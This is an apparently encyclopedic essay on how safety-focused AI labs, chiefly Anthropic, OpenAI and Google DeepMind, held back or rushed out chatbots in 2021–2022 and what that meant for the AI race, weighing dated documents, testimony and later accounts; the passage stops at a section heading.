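# Safety-focused AI labs, their product releases and the AI race since 2022

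## The laboratories and what it means to speed up a race

The AI race of the 2020s is a competition among companies to build, release and sell the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It became visible to the public after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI and one of its main competitors, Anthropic, are safety-focused labs, meaning developers that give reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a founding reason, whether or not they live up to it. Both have taken part in the race, though they have said that they feared one.

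Critics argue that safety-focused labs add to competitive pressure when they build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic answers that a responsible company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" on safety. Perrigo reported both positions in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because "faster" can mean several things and nobody can observe what rivals would have done otherwise.

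### From language model to chatbot

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, engineers run enormous quantities of text through the network, and an automatic procedure makes small changes to the parameters to improve the predictions. Google's LaMDA, from the year before ChatGPT, had up to 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web documents (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022, *LaMDA*).

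A raw model of this kind continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Turning it into a chatbot takes a further stage, fine-tuning, in which people judge its replies. Google's raters marked answers for sense, specificity, interest and safety, and engineers trained LaMDA to predict those marks. In a conversation, the system then generated several candidate replies, dropped those with low safety scores and returned the best of the rest.

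A very common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired workers judge a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and the second model's scores guide the chatbot's training, as Vox explained in a July 2023 report on Anthropic. The human stage matters especially for safety. Cheng and Thoppilan found that LaMDA's safety scores rose with fine-tuning but did not seem to rise with size alone.

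A company does not have to release a model it has trained. By January 2022 researchers across Google were using the pre-trained LaMDA for their own work, including experiments in writing computer programs, while Cheng and Thoppilan still called the safety research "very early". Researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, treated release as a separate choice in their December 2021 paper on a model named Gopher. They listed "controlled or staged release strategies" among the ways to limit harm after training, in a passage quoted by Import AI (2021), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Access to a released model can also range from a few approved testers to anyone with a browser. A launch date is therefore weak evidence of when a model was built, and even weaker evidence of how good a company's best unreleased model is.

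### What the labs had declared by early 2022

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company whose donors, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and they encouraged their researchers to publish.

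In 2018 OpenAI published a charter setting out its strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI warned that the final stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race" that left too little time for safety measures. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

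The pledge applies only late in development, to a rival with the right values (the charter doesn't specify who would judge this), and on terms to be settled case by case. It doesn't cover ordinary product launches. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab with both commitments fears a race but always has a reason to stay near the front of one. Staying there took money, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

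The charter's pledge still stood in 2022, but it has since faded from OpenAI's statements. A later OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, repeated it as a clause about assisting other organisations instead of racing with them. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left it out, as *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) pointed out. Instead, Altman described periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects before proceeding further. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings.

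Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and, according to Perrigo, they founded Anthropic in early 2021. On 28 May, Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding for research on large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. The announcement did not mention a race. Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the immediate term, with deployment to follow.

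*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published by Anthropic researchers in February 2022, addressed the subject more directly. It started from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Scaling laws let a company estimate how much a bigger training run will improve a model before investing in it, which makes the investment less risky. Specific abilities are harder to foresee. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

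Ganguli and colleagues forecast from this combination that profit, scientific interest and prestige would push developers to build and deploy large models despite high uncertainty about what the models could do. They expected the next few years to bring "a proliferation of actors building ever-larger models". They proposed computing power for universities, better testing before release and new forms of oversight, but not a halt. Anthropic was training large models itself, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan later told Vox that it did so because safety research depends on experiments with frontier models.

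Google had made safety commitments, although it was a search and advertising business long before it trained language models and is not a safety-focused lab in the sense above. In its AI Principles of June 2018, it promised to test its systems for safety, design them to be "appropriately cautious" and proceed where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. DeepMind made similar promises when it presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, alongside a study of 21 risks from language models. In *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) wrote that DeepMind would "remain cautious and thoughtful".

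Neither text deals with competitors, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed the Asilomar principles of 2017, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, hosts on its website. Under the "Race Avoidance" principle, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. GeekWire counted more than 800 supporters of the principles, including Musk. Signing a general principle commits a company to very little, but it does show that DeepMind's leadership was worried about a race years before ChatGPT. Hassabis repeated the concern in February 2025, when he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

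### Four ways to speed up a rival

A detailed early account of how racing could erode safety came from inside OpenAI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) defined a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop a technology. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its competitors' places worsen, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety work. Once every company has done so, they stand roughly where they would have stood anyway, but with riskier products. Drug companies also profit from speed, but regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products expensive for them. Askell and colleagues judged those pressures weaker in AI.

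Their argument depends on a reward for being first, and they conceded that AI may not offer one. A company that enters later can use the pioneer's research without funding it, and can know more about the market when it enters. Where those advantages are large, companies have less reason to hurry.

When one company does hurry another along, four different things can change at the rival. They leave different traces.

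| Change at the rival | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier launch | Gap between the planned and the actual release date | Plans that nobody wrote down; a product that was nearly ready anyway |
| Shorter safety review | Time from finished model to release; tests or approvals skipped | Extra reviewers can make a quick review a thorough one |
| More staff or money | Headcount, budgets, computing purchases, transfers from other teams | Increases that managers had approved beforehand |
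| Faster growth in capability | Rise in test scores per year, before and after | A trend that was already steepening; strong models that stay unreleased |

A company can launch a product earlier without improving its models any faster. It might finish a chatbot in January and plan to release it in December, then release it eight months early, in April, because a competitor launched something similar in March. Customers would get the same chatbot that existed in January, and if the research team kept to its schedule, the next model would be no better and would arrive no earlier. The company would lose any safety tests it had planned for those eight months, but it would lose none if the chatbot would have sat idle because managers feared for an older product.

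Extra money and faster progress are more closely connected, though with a delay. Scaling laws imply that a company with more computing power can train a model with lower prediction error, but it first has to raise the funds, obtain the chips and run the training. A surge in investment may improve capability only a year or more later, by which time other causes have also affected it. Some of the money also goes to serving customers and advertising, which does little to improve the next model.

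The danger OpenAI's charter describes, a lack of time for precautions, comes mainly from shorter reviews and faster growth in capability. The effect of an earlier launch by itself is less clear. Altman defends "iterative deployment", or releasing systems step by step, by arguing that society needs time to adjust to each level of AI. On that view, releasing a modest system early can be beneficial, provided that it does not make powerful systems arrive sooner.

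### Counterfactuals and grades of evidence

Each of the four changes is a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Askell and colleagues make this comparison explicit when they claim that, under competition, companies invest less in responsible development "than they otherwise would". To say that ChatGPT sped up Google, one has to estimate when Google would have launched a chatbot, after how much review and at what expense, if OpenAI had waited. A sequence of dates is not enough to make that estimate. Plans from before the event, earlier trends and the behaviour of companies with less reason to react all help.

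Announcements of large language models were already increasing before ChatGPT. Ganguli and colleagues charted public announcements of models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters and found a spike about a year after GPT-3, with models from Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Nine months before ChatGPT, they forecast more and larger models. Some of what followed ChatGPT's launch would therefore have happened without it. OpenAI may still be partly responsible for the earlier increase, since GPT-3 was also its model and the announcements that followed may have been partly a response to it.

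The size of any effect also depends on how soon another company would have made a similar release. If another company would have released an equally striking chatbot three months later, OpenAI's launch brought the public contest forward by only about three months.

Dated documents and events are the best evidence on these questions. A funding announcement, a release or a memo from the time establishes what happened and when, though often not why. The copy consulted must also date from the time, because the wording of copies can differ. OpenAI's website now gives the 2015 founding statement with the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the statement on the day of publication with the ending "as is possible safely". Neither page shows who changed the wording or when, and the press release may have differed from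 the web page from the start. The copy from that day is still the safer guide to what OpenAI told the public in 2015.

Testimony from a named person ranks next, because the speaker has a reputation to lose and others who were present can object. However, memory fades, and people choose what to leave out. Amodei, for example, told Perrigo that his co-founders trusted one another, but declined to comment on whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI.

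Perrigo relied for that on a single unnamed person who had spoken with Amodei at the time and described distrust of Altman and Brockman. Anonymous sources can disclose facts that nobody will state openly, but readers cannot judge their access or motives. An anonymous account is more credible when several outlets obtain it independently or a document later confirms it.

A company's later account of its own motives deserves the most caution, even when it comes from a named executive. Amodei said in May 2024 that he had kept the chatbot Claude from the public in 2022 partly to avoid triggering a race. Outsiders can check that Anthropic had a model and did not release it, but the motive is harder to verify, and by 2024 Anthropic was benefiting from the trust of the many people concerned with AI safety who admired the decision. Hindsight can also make past caution look unnecessary. In 2026 Altman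 called OpenAI's earlier nervousness about releasing its GPT-2 model "misplaced", which is better evidence of his views in 2026 than of how the risks looked beforehand. Such accounts are more credible when they go against the speaker's interests, as when Amodei added that the choice to hold Claude back was "not totally clear-cut".

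## Chatbots built and held back in 2021 and 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot some months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and chose to keep it private. Its leaders have said so several times, but they have given different dates and reasons, and the earliest account below came out more than three months after ChatGPT. Google and DeepMind were also keeping chatbots from the public in this period, so fear of starting a race can't be the only reason a developer would hold one back.

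### Anthropic's research assistants

Papers from the time show that Anthropic was building chatbots within a year of its founding. In December 2021 its researchers published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, about their attempts to make models of up to 52 billion parameters helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method needed no extra training. They put sample conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same manner.

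A second paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed in April 2022. Hired workers talked with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks, while others tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used these choices to train new versions about once a week. People outside the company were therefore talking to an Anthropic chatbot by early 2022, though only as paid testers.

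Anthropic published this method, along with much of the workers' data, so rivals could read how to make a model similar to the one it later held back. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published on 8 March, explains which research the company chose to publish. It generally did not publish "capabilities" research, which makes models better at any sort of task, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It did publish research on "alignment capabilities", meaning methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, and it included RLHF in this category.

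The line is blurry. Anthropic acknowledged that such methods are often economically valuable, and that people in AI safety still argued over whether developing RLHF had really been safety research. Anthropic thought it had been, because later safety methods built on it. RLHF also does much to make a text predictor pleasant enough to sell. But OpenAI probably learned little from the April paper, since its own researchers had described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in much the same way, a few months earlier.

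Anthropic could afford to wait before releasing a product. In April 2022 it announced $580 million in new funding and a team of around 40 people, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). It set the money aside for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Other early investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom Perrigo connects with effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Investors like these were less likely than most to insist on a quick product.

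Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's seven founders, recalled that in the early days they "didn't know if we were necessarily going to make a product" (Lightcone Podcast, *Anthropic Co-founder*, 2025, transcribed by Glasp). OpenAI, by contrast, had started with a billion dollars and famous names, he said.

### The first Claude

Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. By the middle of that year, the model was running as a bot in Slack, the workplace messaging program, according to Summify's summary of an interview with Brown. Perrigo reports that the team was in awe of it and that Amodei found it far more powerful than anything he had seen before.

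That is an impression not backed by test scores, and Amodei could compare Claude only with systems he had access to. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and also kept it private, until March 2023. Claude may well have been better than every chatbot the public could use that summer without being better than OpenAI's best model.

Anthropic could use a model for safety research without releasing it. It argued in its essay that some safety methods only work on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. It also wanted to see how safety methods change as models grow, and to have convincing evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous. It thought some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability.

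The research record partly supports this. Anthropic published its Constitutional AI paper in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the experiments must have been under way while Claude was private. But a company can study a model and sell it at the same time, as Anthropic has done ever since. Giving research priority explains the decision to hold Claude back only if Anthropic had too few people to do both or also feared the effects of a release.

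Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, a history of the company for the Indian magazine Open, describes a disagreement among the staff in the summer of 2022, when about 50 employees discussed on Slack whether to release Claude. Those who wanted to wait feared that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots, and nobody could be sure how much testing those would get. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold Claude back.

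The employees' argument is close to the one Askell and colleagues made at OpenAI in 2019, and it applies even if Claude is perfectly safe. More testing at Anthropic would therefore not have answered it, though testing would have been a good reason to wait if the worry had been about Claude's own behaviour.

Singh was writing four years later, and he quotes no messages from the discussion and names no participants. The season, the size of the staff and Amodei's fear match what Perrigo published in 2024, so Singh's article may not be independent evidence for them. Singh adds the disagreement on Slack, which a surviving message could confirm.

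There was also a safety argument for releasing. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic described a "difficult trade-off": safety research must not accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, but excessive caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It also thought an organisation had to learn to build the latest safety research into real systems quickly. It is unclear whether anyone made this case on Slack in 2022, but the company gave this reasoning once it had begun to deploy Claude.

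### What Anthropic's leaders said afterwards

Four accounts come from the company or its co-founders. Amodei gave one to Perrigo in May 2024 and another on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, which NDTV reported.

| Account | When the model existed | Why the company held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | First version trained in spring 2022 | To give safety research priority over public deployment |
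| Amodei in Perrigo, 2024 | Training had just finished in summer 2022 | To avoid triggering a race; to continue safety testing |
| Brown, August 2025, summarised by Summify | Slack version in mid-2022 | Uncertainty about its effect on society; too little infrastructure to serve users |
| Amodei in NDTV, February 2026 | "Early version" in 2022, before ChatGPT | To avoid an arms race that left too little time to build safely |

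The dates can be reconciled, because a company may fine-tune several versions of a model before it has one worth launching. Anthropic could have trained a first Claude in the spring and had a better one ready for a release decision in the summer, but no document from 2022 confirms this. The length of the wait depends on which date is used. A model trained in the spring was six to nine months old when ChatGPT appeared, while Perrigo puts about three months between Amodei's decision and ChatGPT, which would place the decision around the end of August.

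The motives are harder to reconcile, because the emphasis moves from research in 2023 to a race in 2024 and 2026. Anthropic was already concerned about races in March 2023, which counts against the suspicion that Amodei added this motive later, once everyone could see that there was a race. In its essay that month, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems. It did not explicitly connect that warning to Claude, but it mentioned the decision directly after explaining that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing about them.

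The forecast that Ganguli and colleagues published in February 2022 shows that people at Anthropic were thinking about competitive pressure several months before they had to decide about Claude. This makes the race motive plausible, but it can't show how much that motive influenced the decision that summer.

Brown's interview adds a more ordinary reason. A public chatbot needs a great many processors and software to share them among users, and a company of 50 people that had raised money for research had not built much of this. The explanation is somewhat more believable because it doesn't flatter the company. However, it comes from a summary of the interview, so the wording may be Summify's rather than Brown's, which limits its weight as evidence.

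If Brown's reason is right, Anthropic could not have opened Claude to millions of people in August 2022. It could have started with a waiting list or a few business customers, or spent some months preparing for a bigger launch, and by then ChatGPT might have come out anyway. Holding Claude back would still have been a real decision, but Anthropic would have given up less by making it.

Anthropic's leaders have also given two accounts of how the wait ended. In 2023 Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. According to NDTV's quotes from the podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic waited until "someone else did", then concluded that the arms race had begun and that the company could release its model.

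ChatGPT would have satisfied both conditions, so they led to the same result for Claude. As general rules they differ, and the 2023 version is more demanding. The first condition lets a lab release a model that is roughly level with what the public already has, but gives it a reason to hold back one that is well ahead, even during a race. Under the second, that reason disappears once any competitor has started a race.

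### The price of waiting

Perrigo estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In the 2026 remarks NDTV reported, Amodei similarly said that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it. He said the world had "probably" gained a few months in return, but whether it did depends on what rivals would have done if Claude had come first.

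People in AI safety who admired the decision saw it as what economists call a costly signal, an action that shows someone's intentions because it requires a real sacrifice. Perrigo found that many of them considered Amodei's warnings about AI more credible than Altman's similar ones.

The strength of the signal depends on how much Anthropic appeared to be giving up in the summer of 2022. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune. But no chatbot had yet become a mass product, and the figure of billions relies on hindsight about ChatGPT. It also assumes that Claude would have been as popular and that Anthropic could have kept it running. Anthropic certainly gave up an opportunity, but its value was less certain then than it looks now.

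By 2026 the story was also useful to the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, called the company's unusual governance "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". An expensive act of caution is good evidence of such a commitment, so Amodei's admission that Anthropic lost the consumer market was partly in the company's interest.

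Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory in which two prisoners must each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. In Amodei's comparison, staying silent corresponds to acting responsibly, and the market rewards the company that takes the risk. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the incentives so that companies no longer faced this choice.

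The problem gets worse with more than two labs, since a single impatient developer can start the race for all of them. Amodei said on the podcast that in 2022 "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", according to NDTV. Anthropic's restraint could therefore delay a public race only until one of those companies released a model. He also called the situation a "one-time overhang", apparently meaning that a powerful model existed that the public had not yet seen, and that this could happen only once.

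When people play the game repeatedly, they can sometimes keep up cooperation by rewarding restraint with restraint, but only if each player can see what the others are doing. Anthropic had not announced Claude, and its competitors knew little about it beyond a rumour that reached OpenAI, so they could hardly respond to Anthropic's restraint with their own. Telling them might have helped, but it would also have revealed how good Claude was, the information most likely to make them hurry.

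### LaMDA and Sparrow

Google had a much larger business to protect, and it held back a chatbot for longer. It presented LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021, showing prepared conversations in which the system answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Outsiders could not try it until August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, when Google began letting small groups of people in the United States use it through an app named AI Test Kitchen. The app limited them to a few narrow demonstrations, such as breaking a goal into smaller tasks.

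Some of Google's reasons were published before ChatGPT's release. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" (2022) named safety and factual accuracy as the main problems, and a search company has obvious reason to worry about a system that makes up facts. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the researchers behind the chatbot, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for public access. Executives turned them down, at least once because the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

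Google's leaders spoke most directly about reputation in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, answered that Google had more reputational risk than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported at the time. Dean was defending a choice that had just begun to look like a mistake, so his answer deserves some caution, but it fits how Google had treated LaMDA for the previous year and a half.

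The Anthropic employees in Singh's account were worried about what other companies would do next, whereas a company concerned for its reputation worries about what its own chatbot might say to users. In the summer of 2022 the two cases looked alike from outside, because each company had a capable chatbot that almost nobody else could use. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is therefore weak evidence of its motive, and the case that it acted out of concern about a race has to rest on what its leaders wrote and said.

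DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, was closer to Anthropic's research assistants. In September 2022, DeepMind described it as a research model and a proof of concept. DeepMind gave Sparrow 23 rules, including not to make threats or claim to be a person. It used human feedback to train Sparrow to follow these rules and to support its answers with evidence from Google searches. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. When they asked it factual questions, it gave a plausible answer backed by evidence 78% of the time.

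Those results show that Sparrow still made too many mistakes, a reason for keeping it in the laboratory that had nothing to do with competitors. Hassabis told TIME in January 2023 that DeepMind was considering a private beta, a trial for selected users, sometime that year. He wanted to take the time to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and said it was right to be cautious.

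## Why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it already had a better model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August and was still testing. At one point its managers considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Instead, they released a chatbot built on an older model after a sprint of about two weeks. Participants have described the haste on the record. Anonymous insiders have attributed it to fear of competitors, and some of them to a rumour about Claude.

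### A chatbot on the bench

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a model searched the internet and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), WebGPT's conversational interface gave researchers the idea of building a similar one for GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022. The researchers first wanted the chat interface as a training tool, because conversations would give them a steady supply of human feedback for RLHF, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune eight weeks after the launch.

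OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference in 2022 and got almost no attention. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers hadn't taken to ChatGPT because they didn't know what to talk to it about. The team also gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, recalled that about 10% of them used it every day, which the team only later recognised as a promising sign.

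That autumn Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot to work on assistants for particular fields, according to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The team had considered tools for meetings, writing and coding. Specialised assistants ran into problems too, partly because OpenAI lacked the right data to train them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on the chat interface, wanted to keep it general.

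*Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters account of the two companies' rivalry, describes another project. According to four unnamed people cited in the full text, which The Indian Express carried, some employees were building a "super-assistant" on OpenAI's most advanced models while Schulman worked separately on his interface. They also described the idea of a March 2023 launch with GPT-4.

Brockman recalled a chatbot that OpenAI had set aside, while Reuters' sources described one with a possible launch date. They may have been recalling different projects or different months. In either account, OpenAI had a working chat system at the start of November and no firm plan to release it before the end of the year.

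### Two weeks to launch

The order to release ChatGPT came in mid-November. One person told Reuters that suddenly "we got to ship this in two weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim gave The Verge the same timing on the record, and said the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. *Inside ChatGPT*, an interview in Lenny's Newsletter with the product's head, Nick Turley, describes a 10-day sprint. Both figures would fit a decision around 16 November, with the intensive work starting a few days later.

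Some employees wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after it produced false research. Fedus and Kim said that Schulman cast the deciding vote and that Altman also pushed for an early release. Altman described a larger role for himself, telling Bloomberg that the rest of the company had asked why he was making them launch it, according to Fast Company Middle East. Reuters' sources also say he ordered the release. If they are right, Altman may have had reasons he didn't share with the research team, so the fact that the researchers didn't mention Anthropic is only weak evidence against the rumour.

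Kim said the team had already built much of the system but had not tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team therefore spent much of the sprint on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI waited about seven months after training GPT-4 to release it, but GPT-3.5 was a weaker model that the company knew better. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in almost the same way as InstructGPT and had learned from earlier releases such as GPT-3 and the programming model Codex.

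In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and sometimes followed harmful instructions. The company used an automatic filter against some kinds of unsafe content and expected it to make mistakes. OpenAI had evidently found many of ChatGPT's faults before users did. No schedule for a March launch is known, so it is unclear how much more testing that launch would have allowed.

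Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that many OpenAI employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched (quoted in Willison, 2023).

OpenAI's board seems to have been no better informed. Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable goals, and former directors testified at the trial in May 2026. Helen Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

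Neither witness was neutral. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and Toner was describing a pattern of secrecy that she said led the board to remove Altman in 2023. Still, they agree on the main point, and both testified under oath. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome doesn't contradict their testimony about ChatGPT. Their testimony suggests that the decision was hurried, but it is also consistent with OpenAI considering ChatGPT a research demo too minor to mention to its directors.

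### Which rival?

In February 2023, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose published the earliest detailed report on OpenAI's motives. He wrote that some executives had feared rivals would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots, and had also wanted feedback from users. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a short commentary on the column, Willison took the fear of being upstaged to be the main reason. The Verge, also citing the Times, reported that some of the team worried competitors would reach the market first. Neither Willison nor The Verge identifies Anthropic as the competitor.

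Reuters' four sources said that OpenAI heard about Anthropic's chatbot and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. Reuters concluded from this that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

The two reports are compatible, since Anthropic may have been one of the rivals Roose's sources had in mind. A general fear of competitors could have built up over months and led to a launch at almost any time, but a rumour in mid-November would also explain why people who had been ready to wait until March suddenly had two weeks to launch.

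Roose wrote two months after the launch, when memories were fresh and the public could not yet use Claude. Reuters published its story in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each trying to be the first to sell shares to the public. By then, people knew how large Anthropic had become and could easily have given it a larger part in their accounts of 2022. People may also speak more freely after three and a half years, especially if they have left the company.

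Hao and Warzel had already reported the rumour in 2023, more than two years before the 2026 account. Their article said that talk of an Anthropic chatbot was spreading inside OpenAI before the launch, so at least two newsrooms have published the story.

It is still unclear how many independent witnesses there are. Hao and Warzel may have spoken to some of the people who later spoke to Reuters. If four employees heard the same explanation at the same meeting, their accounts are good evidence of what managers told the staff but amount to one source on why Altman acted. Reuters doesn't say whether any of them discussed the decision with him. Schulman, who would probably know, had left for Anthropic by 2024 and did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Verge doesn't quote any of the OpenAI employees it interviewed as mentioning Claude.

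OpenAI could easily have heard about Claude. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and presumably still had friends there. Anthropic's whole staff knew about Claude by the summer, and its paid testers had used earlier assistants. An investor might have mentioned Claude, or an outsider might have seen a demonstration. Reuters does not say which of these happened, if any.

News that Anthropic had a good chatbot would give OpenAI a reason to improve its own, but a two-week deadline makes sense mainly if Altman thought Anthropic was about to launch. Anthropic had decided months earlier to hold Claude back, which its chief executive later said was to avoid starting a race. If the rumour was that Anthropic would release Claude soon, OpenAI was hurrying to beat a launch that Anthropic hadn't scheduled. Anthropic's secrecy would then have done some harm, because OpenAI could learn that the model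 existed without learning that Anthropic meant to wait.

### Reasons that did not depend on Claude

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it wanted to learn from users. In the launch post, it called the release a research preview and a step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, and it offered prizes of up to $500 in credits in a feedback contest. Altman later wrote that customers had enjoyed talking to the company's models in a testing area for developers. Fast Company Middle East quoted him as saying he thought a demo built around that experience would show people something important about the future and help OpenAI make its models better and safer.

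Wanting user feedback is a believable reason for releasing an older model before GPT-4, because OpenAI could use what it learned over the winter to improve the new one. But it doesn't explain the deadline very well. GPT-3.5 had been available since early 2022, so a company that mainly wanted feedback could have started collecting it in the summer or waited until the new year. Turley told The Verge that he would certainly not have chosen to ship right before a winter holiday if he had known how big ChatGPT would be.

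Forbes gave a different explanation in the passage that Willison quoted. It said OpenAI returned to the general chatbot in November because its specialised tools had not caught on inside the company and because products such as Stable Diffusion had set off a surge of activity in AI. Stable Diffusion is an image generator that its developers, including the London company Stability AI, had made free to download that August. Brockman told Kahn that releasing ChatGPT was almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and that he had doubted it would work. If OpenAI had run out of better ideas, it would have had some reason to try the chatbot on the public even without Anthropic.

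An email Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 gives some evidence of how he thought about competitors. He wanted to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He added that this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison reproduced part of it.

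Altman's email is about a different product, and the rival he names is Stability, not Anthropic. But he wrote it two months before ChatGPT's release, and not for the public. It shows that he already saw a release as a way to get ahead of competitors about six weeks before the rumour of Claude is supposed to have reached him. That makes Reuters' account easier to believe, since he was already inclined to act on such a rumour. It also makes Claude less essential to the explanation, because news of a chatbot from Stability or Google might well have had the same effect.

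A last possible motive is money. Kahn noted that OpenAI was raising a large investment round when it launched ChatGPT, and that a cynic might connect the two. Documents he had seen showed a projected net loss of $544.5 million for 2022, excluding employee stock options, on less than $30 million in revenue. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion. OpenAI called the timing coincidental. Few of its employees thought the demo would attract enough attention to impress an investor, which supports the company's account.

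OpenAI had reason to hurry even though it expected little from the chatbot, because an early launch seemed low-risk. A failure would waste a few weeks of a small team's time, while OpenAI could lose much more if a competitor's chatbot succeeded first. Fear of being beaten was probably one cause of the rush, and the rumour about Claude may well have determined the launch date. It is much less certain whether OpenAI would have waited until March without the rumour.

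### How far forward the launch moved

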